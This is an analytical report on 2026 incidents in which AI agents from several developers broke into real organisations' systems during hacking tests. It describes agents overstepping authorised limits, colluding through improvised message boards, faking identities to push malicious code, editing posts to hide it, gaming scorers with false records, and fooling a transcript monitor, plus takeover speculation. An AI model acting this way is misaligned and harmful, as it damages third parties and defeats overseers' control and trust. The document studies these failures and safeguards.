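The scoring scheme from the first section shows why faulty tasks are so harmful. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that cannot be done honestly. If all eight are honest, they all score 0 and nothing changes. If seven are honest and one passes by cheating, the average is 0.125. Training then makes the cheat more probable, in proportion to its margin of 0.875 above the average, and makes every honest attempt slightly less probable, including any that ended by saying frankly that the task was broken. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but cannot catch every one at the scale of its training. It is now adding graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which should counteract this effect when they work.

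The message boards may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, with an official tool that lets one agent hand parts of a job to others. In the training records it found rare cases in which agents without this tool had improvised their own channel, often after one agent left a file for its own use and another found it. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of the team training. During one of the runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, rose sharply.

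OpenAI had also trained the research model while the earlier board and the accidental route to the internet were open. Agents that found them could get answers and pass their tasks, and training could then reinforce that behaviour. The containment fault in May and June therefore probably helped to cause the training fault that led to the breach of the repaired barrier in July. A developer that used the same method in a better-sealed training environment might have had a milder problem.

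Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, so a misunderstanding of the task does not explain it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but put them aside when another agent posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. The models could evidently recognise the limit, but this had little effect on what most of the agents on the board did.

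It is unclear how much of this was caused by training. A rise during a training run suggests that training contributed, but a model also becomes more capable during training and so finds more holes. OpenAI has not described a comparison run without team training or without faulty tasks, which would be better evidence, and the outside investigators could not check its analysis. Several OpenAI researchers did tell them that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's findings are in one respect more credible because the company is making an embarrassing admission, that its own training rewarded cheating. But it is probably more comfortable to admit to a problem that every leading model has than to admit to having ignored an alert.

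The behaviour also appeared in more than one OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the attack. On 19 July a third model, whose later training was different, used materials left by the earlier agents to regain control of part of OpenAI's own systems. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected them during training or testing, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary. Although some of these cases involved only unwanted posts on websites, the cases make it harder to accept OpenAI's description of July as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events.

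### Which of these practices other developers share

In Kelley's terms, the evidence from inside OpenAI shows high consistency but cannot establish consensus. One way to assess consensus is to check which other developers follow each of the practices behind the intrusion.

| Practice | Other developers |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks | Nearly all leading developers do this |
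| Faulty or impossible tasks in training | Probably common in very large training runs, but developers seldom publish figures |
| Training agents to work in teams | Some do, including the Chinese developer Moonshot AI for its Kimi K2.5 model |
| Testing hacking ability with safeguards off | A common way to measure what a model can do at most |
| Leaving such tests without a monitor on the models' reasoning | Unknown for most developers |
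| Restarting tests after several alerts | Public evidence for OpenAI only |

Most of the practices that gave the agents a reason to cheat are common among developers. ExploitGym is public, so any developer that uses the full set gives its models the same impossible tasks. The practices that let the agents continue for days are either OpenAI's own or ones that outsiders know little about.

However, two developers can follow the same practice and get different results. OpenAI had pushed the research model unusually hard towards persistence, and a rival might train for less of it, remove more of the faulty tasks or already reward a model for stopping. The behaviour of other developers' models is better evidence than their training methods. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, and Anthropic found intrusions when it searched its own records.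 Going beyond set limits to finish a task therefore looks fairly common across developers' models, but OpenAI's is still the only case of an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

### How people read the incident

OpenAI started with the narrower reading. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says it first saw the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and only later understood that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". By the end of August it was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Others had used the phrase within days, and Booth had written on 24 July that the whole industry needed to learn from the incident.

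OpenAI's evidence supports the first half of its phrase better than the second, the warning to the world. That warning applies only if other developers' models are capable of something similar, which OpenAI could not show from its own records. A company in trouble also benefits from presenting its failure as a lesson for everyone. Still, the sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication came from practices that rivals use at least in part, so they had good reason to look for the same problem.

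Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that his requests included $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of details for others in the industry to study. These requests put the responsibility on one company without assuming that the others are safe.

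Several people in security and technology were less inclined to generalise. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, and suspected that OpenAI welcomed the attention. News that a model is very good at hacking can be good advertising for its maker. But his suspicion fits the August documents less well, because they record missed alerts, which a marketing department would not have chosen to publicise.

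The journalist Eoin Higgins went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), arguing that the agents were "not properly restricted" and had followed a logical path to an outside server, and that words such as "cheating" and "hacking" came from an industry that likes to stress how powerful its products are. He is right about the restrictions. OpenAI left a monitor off these tests, which is the best argument for Aviv Nahum's similar view that such incidents were preventable. But the case against "cheating" is weak, because agents wrote that they were outside their task and spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Outside investigators examined the transcripts that show this, so the findings do not depend on OpenAI's publicity.

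Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, blamed greed and wanted OpenAI's management replaced. If the Times story is accurate, his case against the executives is strong. That case explains why nobody was watching the agents, but not why they behaved as they did. New managers who kept the same training would end up with the same models.

Another critic blamed the training but still held one company responsible. In a post framed as a sincere question on an AI risk forum, a former sociology student wrote that they could not explain the outcome without "gross negligence, malice or recklessness" by those who designed the training procedure. Nothing OpenAI or the investigators have published contains evidence of malice, and OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the cheats it had noticed. Negligence is more plausible, mainly because staff saw the unauthorised communication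 in May and the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Showing that the training procedure itself was negligent would require comparing it with what a careful developer does, and nobody has published that comparison.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in a personal capacity. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cases of reward hacking known six months before. Cotra had expected to find a handful of agents that had escaped separately, but instead found a large organisation of them. Cotra thought the next step could be agents that hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control as the company hands more work to them.

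The transcripts support what Cotra says about scale and cooperation, but the percentage is an impression, because there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The evidence on concealment is weaker. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, but those the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra answers that they could easily have done so if people had been the obstacle, which is possible but untested. The forecast is also about leading models in general, while nearly all the evidence for it comes from two models at one company.

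A blogger who had followed the incident in a series of posts had a different complaint, that OpenAI saw the problem as "mostly prosaic" and was fixing the particular symptoms that had shown up in July. The blogger especially objected to OpenAI describing system prompts and monitors as ways to reduce misalignment, when they mostly keep a misaligned model from doing harm. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Such a large improvement from a simple change makes the omission look worse. But the underlying model is the same with or without those instructions, and among tens of thousands of agents a rare lapse by one can spread to the others.

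The blogger also rejected the idea that the incident was a rare coincidence, and the evidence supports this. By OpenAI's own account, impossible tasks led agents to look for help, persistence kept them looking until they found the board, and messages from other agents there drew them into the attack. Yet OpenAI had listed these three factors as if they had merely happened to occur together.

OpenAI plans to change its training as well as its security and monitoring, and it paused some training while it strengthened its security. But its plans are much more definite about monitoring than about training. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and the company now requires monitors on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Its promises about training are mostly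 to expand or improve existing work, and in August it gave no figures for how much that work reduces cheating. Another developer could copy the monitoring rules almost unchanged, but would learn little from the August documents about how to train a model that does not need such monitoring.

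## What other developers found when they looked

Anthropic began checking its own models for similar behaviour on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It searched 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, four of the runs hit the same company, so the six runs amounted to three incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

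Such cases are easy to miss. Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, so a developer that read 500 of those transcripts at random would have had a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts, which the company came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic reported in September that it had then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them from outside its security tests, and found nothing else as severe. A developer can search honestly and still miss incidents, so a rival's clean result means little unless the rival also explains how many runs it searched and how.

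### What the Claude models did

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them with it. The prompts also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data, deleted an account and continued until it lost access. An unreleased research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

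Claude Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It decided to plant malicious code on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, because it had read that someone at its fictional target would install a package with a certain name. It noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded again that the internet it could see was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, so it looked for a phone number to get one, then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before it found a free email provider. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. They were probably all security scanners, but one leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

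The January incident resembles the one at OpenAI, where agents had no safe way to give up on an impossible task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to the flag and broke into an outsider's machine.

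### How Anthropic revised its judgement

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had given the models false information, and they had apparently acted on it in good faith. The newest of the three models was the one that had stopped, which gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models would behave better.

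Anthropic had partly revised this account by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It still described a failure of operational security, but added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

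Anthropic published most of its evidence for the change in September. Its researchers had edited what the models could see at various points in the transcripts, restarted the models from there, and recorded whether they went ahead. One restart point came just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When the researchers strengthened the signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If Mythos 5 had been attacking because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, the second share should have fallen as the first rose. It gave up that route only when a line it could see stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

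Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already accepted that. But a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A better prompt would probably have prevented that incident. The research model's decision to stop looks partly like luck. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

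Each of these reruns starts in the middle of an attack, which alone makes a model more likely to continue, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Both problems affect the absolute rates more than a comparison between two versions of the same rerun, so the contrast for Mythos 5 is stronger evidence than any single percentage. Anthropic's July judgement depended on claims about what its models believed, and the company later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

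### OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported two more incidents with its models, both in tests that outside organisations ran. One of those organisations was Irregular, the security-testing company whose exercises Anthropic had also used. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target.

The next developer was Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" and promised a full retrospective. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News, and Irregular agreed that it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

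Google took longer to acknowledge its incidents. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, again in a test by Irregular. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a public code repository. The Wall Street Journal broke the story and Google confirmed it on 18 September, although Irregular says it had notified all the developers concerned in late July. For the roughly seven weeks in between, outsiders could not have known whether Google had no incidents to report or had not disclosed them.

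According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment. Anthropic had said much the same in July. Google may be right, but Anthropic's research model had also stopped, and only the reruns showed how rarely it would do so.

A much milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi's cyber defence skills when the model found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It copied the test's official files and searched them for the solutions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. This was reward hacking, but Kimi attacked nobody. The account comes from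 the tester, not from Moonshot. Frontier Security admitted to a leak in its sandbox but put more weight on the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, blamed the tester's configuration, as Callahan reported. The start-up described a training fault and AISI a containment fault, and the two explanations are compatible.

| Developer and model | Who ran the test | Internet access | What the model did |
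|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research model and GPT-5.6 Sol (July intrusion) | OpenAI | Restricted, but agents broke out | Attacked Hugging Face in a group of about 700 |
| Anthropic, four Claude models | Irregular's exercises | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems in seven runs |
| OpenAI, model not named | Irregular | Open by mistake | Broke into a website |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Open by mistake | Broke into a company and changed its systems |
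| Google, Gemini | Irregular | Open by mistake | Broke into three companies' systems, then stopped |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | AISI | Open on purpose | Took 17 unauthorised actions, some involving fake identities |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Open on purpose | Took two unauthorised actions |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Open by mistake | Looked up the answers |

### Seven models in one test

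AISI's case is better than the others for comparing developers, because the institute gave seven models the same kind of challenge and published the number of runs. It had left internet access open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and shut the tests down within about an hour.

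According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, all aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

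Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, which weakens the case that the fault lies in one model. A Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found them. GPT-5.6 Sol's run used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity.

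The test also encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task, and no prompt ruled out deceiving people. However, agents did so even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic's tests support the view that Mythos 5 is unusual. Its researchers built a simulated exercise that reproduced the worst behaviour from its own incidents and from AISI's. The task could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The figure was 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably too high, because the program that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the ranking is rough. Still,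 Anthropic trained all four models by broadly the same method, so differences this large are hard to attribute to the company as a whole or to the general method. They point to details of how each model was trained.

### A shared contractor and shared habits

The break-ins by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all occurred in exercises supplied by Irregular. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers made up a company name without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. Internet access was on by mistake, and models from several customers targeted the real site. In one instance, a model went to another site with a similar name. Irregular regards all the disclosures that followed Anthropic's as the same underlying issue, not separate incidents.

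Several developers share this containment fault, so, as in the worked example, the later disclosures add less evidence than the same number of independent disclosures would. But Irregular's misnamed company cannot explain all the incidents. Anthropic's other incidents took place in different exercises from the same contractor, and AISI, Frontier Security and OpenAI ran their own tests.

An open connection also doesn't explain what a model does with it. The best way to separate the two readings would be to keep the test the same and change only the model, and Irregular came close to doing this by accident. Models from four developers attacked real systems, so the behaviour is not peculiar to one firm's training. But an honest mistake would look the same from outside. A prompt had told the models that they were offline, and a real company had the target's name, so even a careful human tester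 might have been fooled for a while. Anthropic had to rerun the transcripts to learn that Opus 4.7 mostly held back when it saw a notice forbidding access, while Mythos 5 needed much blunter evidence. Meta, Google and OpenAI would have to do the same for their models that Irregular tested.

It would also help to know how often each developer's models attacked real systems. Irregular gives one combined figure for all developers, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If one developer's models had done so in 1 run out of 12,000 and another's in 1 out of 200,000, the first developer would need to explain its higher rate. Irregular maintains that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any one model, since the real site was so badly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable point about skill, but it doesn't address whether a model should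 have checked that it had permission.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepted that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or monitored the runs. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side could have different expectations of how a test would run. Any company that hands part of a dangerous job to a contractor risks such a gap, and a developer that used a different tester could easily have one too.

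Testing with safeguards off is more widespread. AISI calls it common practice, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did it in the tests that went wrong. But it is a limited explanation for what went wrong, because the safeguards are mainly filters that stop customers from using a model to hack. With the filters on, a tester would have nothing to measure. When Anthropic tried them on its transcripts, they blocked each exercise within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack.

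These tests lacked a monitor that could detect when a run crossed the limits of the exercise and stop it. Such a monitor is hard to build. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. OpenAI had found that a monitor on its agents' reasoning would have flagged the problem before the July intrusion, so the same kind of safeguard may work on one developer's model and fail on another's. Anthropic's newer monitors, which look for attempts to escape a sandbox and can block them as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

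### Training a model on tasks that reward cheating

None of this explains where the tendency comes from. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks were partly to blame, so it deliberately trained a model on them. It chose 80 of its real reinforcement learning environments, each consisting of a task with its tools and scoring. All of them allowed reward hacking, because either a model had already cheated in them during an actual training run or reviewers had found that it could. Anthropic then placed the trained model in simulations where a second language model supplied the result of every action, so that no attack could reach anything real.

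The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same cyberattack simulations on the version of the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

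In September, Anthropic reported results for one of these scenarios, a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The exercise had no honest solution, and a message board held notes from other agents on how to get in. The model trained to cheat, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did.

The strongest part of the experiment is the comparison of the same model before and after the extra training, since it isolates the effect of the 80 environments. The result supports the view that the problem lies in training methods developers share. Nobody had asked for a model that attacks other companies. The behavior came from ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks Anthropic already had. Any developer that trains on enough exploitable tasks could presumably get a similar result.

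The production models support the firm-specific reading. They came from the same company and the same general method, but Anthropic had worked hard to find and repair bad tasks. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training for one model, Mythos Preview, after noticing signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and in April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. If this work kept the production models from attacking, a developer's diligence makes a large difference to what the shared method produces.

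That second inference is less secure than the first. Anthropic did not train an otherwise normal production model without the repairs, so it cannot tell how much they contributed. The experiment also concentrated bad tasks in its 80 environments, and nobody has published how the behaviour changes as the share of bad tasks rises from, say, 1% to 10%. Another developer therefore could not use the experiment to set a limit on bad tasks.

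The zeros are also uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of error for the 38% of about 26% to 52%, which is consistent with about 50 runs. If it also ran each production model 50 times, a model that attacks in 1% of runs would still score zero 60% of the time. Among 20,000 agents, a 1% rate would mean 200 attackers. Mythos 5 also shows the risk of relying on a single simulation. It scored zero in this one after attacking real organisations in two separate sets of tests.

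Anthropic's incidents may have a partly different cause. Its researchers searched the training records for biased reasoning, their new name for motivated reasoning, and found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes. For example, a model would recognise that a shortcut broke the rules and then take it because the tests would not check for it. The rate did not rise during training, though one would expect it to if training were rewarding the habit. The researchers could not identify a root cause. The experiment with the 80 environments therefore probably explains behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents better than it explains what went wrong with Mythos 5.

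The records for Mythos 5 contain a more specific clue, because Anthropic trained two versions of it. One was trained partly on deliberately impossible tasks, with a reward for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model.

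Every developer faces this trade-off between caution and usefulness, because customers dislike a model that gives up or asks too many questions. But Anthropic chose to remove the impossible tasks, and a rival that kept them might have had less trouble. OpenAI is now adding rewards for stopping safely, so it appears to have reached a similar view of what its models lacked.

### What outside investigators could settle

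Developers selected and interpreted most of this evidence about themselves. METR had tried a more independent approach before the summer. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

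METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The July intrusion at Hugging Face came uncomfortably close to what METR had described.

The four companies are also the ones whose models later broke into real systems in Irregular's exercises. METR found grounds for concern at several developers when none of them had a public scandal of this kind to explain away. It was more independent than a company reporting on itself, because the companies had no right to approve the final publication. However, they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have dropped out without the public learning of it. METR acknowledges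 that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. As a result, although the findings can show that a risk is common to the industry, they can't show that it is much worse at one developer than at the others, which somebody who blames a single firm would need to know.

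Investigations of particular incidents could fill some of this gap if they also examined causes. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover the training that had produced the behaviour. Its agreement with Anthropic looks broader, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. In describing it, Anthropic does not say whether METR may examine training data and rewards. Without those, METR would have to take Anthropic's account of the two versions of Mythos 5 largely on trust. AISI is also arranging a review with METR.

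An investigator with access to several developers could start by running each developer's models through a repaired copy of Irregular's exercise thousands of times, with the same prompts and a simulated outside company, and counting how often they attacked that company. Anthropic's experience suggests adding a version with a plain notice that access is forbidden, to separate models that misunderstand their limits from models that disregard them. A model that concludes the simulation isn't real will be right, but this drawback applies to all the developers and so matters less for a comparison.

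The next step would be to compare those rates with the developers' training records. If models attack more often when their developers left more broken or exploitable tasks in training, the industry has a fault that each firm can measure and reduce, and a firm that did not try to do so deserves blame for its share. If models from a developer with very few such tasks attack just as often, cleaning up the tasks will not be enough, and the case against the training method itself becomes much stronger.

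## What rival developers and governments did after the 2026 disclosures

Developers and governments responded to the summer 2026 disclosures without any published comparison of that kind. According to the argument about warning shots, rivals will call themselves more careful and change nothing. Anthropic does not fit that prediction well, because it searched its own records, suspended some training and wrote new rules for outside testers. But several other developers have reported neither an incident nor a search, and governments directed most of their questions to the two companies that had disclosed the most.

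### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

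The new safeguards use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, so a rival that doesn't monitor can use that power for something else.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model for a partly different reason. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Astra had played no part in the intrusion, and the framework, which dates from 2023, already required OpenAI to slow down in such a case, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay is therefore weak evidence that the intrusion changed OpenAI's behaviour. It was also short, as GPT-6 Astra had launched by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

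Two weeks later OpenAI paused training again, this time on its most capable models. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. By 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the second pause evidently did not stop new releases for long, although a company can release a model it trained before a pause.

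People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much the July intrusion proved. Some saw it as a one-off because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. But by then OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. That total includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. The July intrusion may still have been unusually severe, but the tendency behind it had clearly appeared in many other cases.

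### Anthropic's pauses and its rules for testers

Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its internal ones. It also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic said that by 31 August both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending human review or a better monitor.

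Anthropic added a monitor to its tests. When it blocks an escape attempt, it also ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it modified the version of the monitor used in training to give models less incentive to learn to avoid detection.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules. Tests should have no internet access by default, and the tester should check this before each evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. During those runs, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

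Two of the rules concern what a model is likely to do if the barrier fails. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, and they should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, which would make a statement about access false.

These rules bind only Anthropic and its partners. A contractor that tests several developers' models might adopt them for all its customers, but Anthropic cannot require it to. OpenAI announced a review of its own outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access. Irregular, the contractor whose exercises led to most of the break-ins, was also working on new standards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

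Anthropic's public comments fit the prediction better than its actions did. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its own reinforcement learning.

### Developers that disclosed late or not at all

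According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google considered its three break-ins cases of "mistaken identity", not misalignment, and so had not disclosed them before The Wall Street Journal approached it. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had "acted appropriately". Sabin reported that Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. As far as is known, Google has not said publicly whether it searched its other tests for similar cases.

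Google's reason for silence is a poor basis for deciding what to disclose. Anthropic at first judged its own incidents in much the same way, but published them anyway and later revised its judgement. If a developer discloses only the incidents it already regards as misalignment, outsiders lack the evidence to check whether it judged the others correctly.

Other developers' silence is even harder to interpret. In late July, KQED pointed out in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had revealed no similar events, but that some might still have occurred. Meta and Google acknowledged incidents within two months, and Google's had happened in May. The incident with Moonshot's Kimi K3 became public through the company that was testing the model.

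No comparable report is widely known from xAI, Mistral, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. These companies may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have found something and kept it private. There is also no public sign that they changed their training because of what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

These companies' silence may not mean that they are safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four whose models are known to have broken into real systems, received the four highest grades, from C+ to D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies that test more and share more will tend to report more incidents, even if their models are no worse. Some of the lower-ranked companies' models may also not have been good enough at hacking to break in.

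Some people at other AI companies treated the July intrusion as relevant to the whole industry. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Michele Catasta of Replit, which makes AI programming tools, wanted the "entire industry" to prepare for more such events. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, asked for a detailed transcript, partly to learn whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking. These requests to learn from OpenAI's incident did not commit anyone to a change.

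Competition with China is a common excuse for not slowing down. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* describes the argument that a pause would hand the lead to Chinese developers, which show no sign of pausing. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company or country, and the cost of monitoring makes it stronger. It is a much weaker reason not to search old test records, because a developer can search them while training continues.

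### Letters and questions from governments

In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security. Representative Greg Casar wanted the heads of both companies to testify to Congress. Google's incidents were not yet public, but the officials could have asked every large developer whether it had checked for similar ones.

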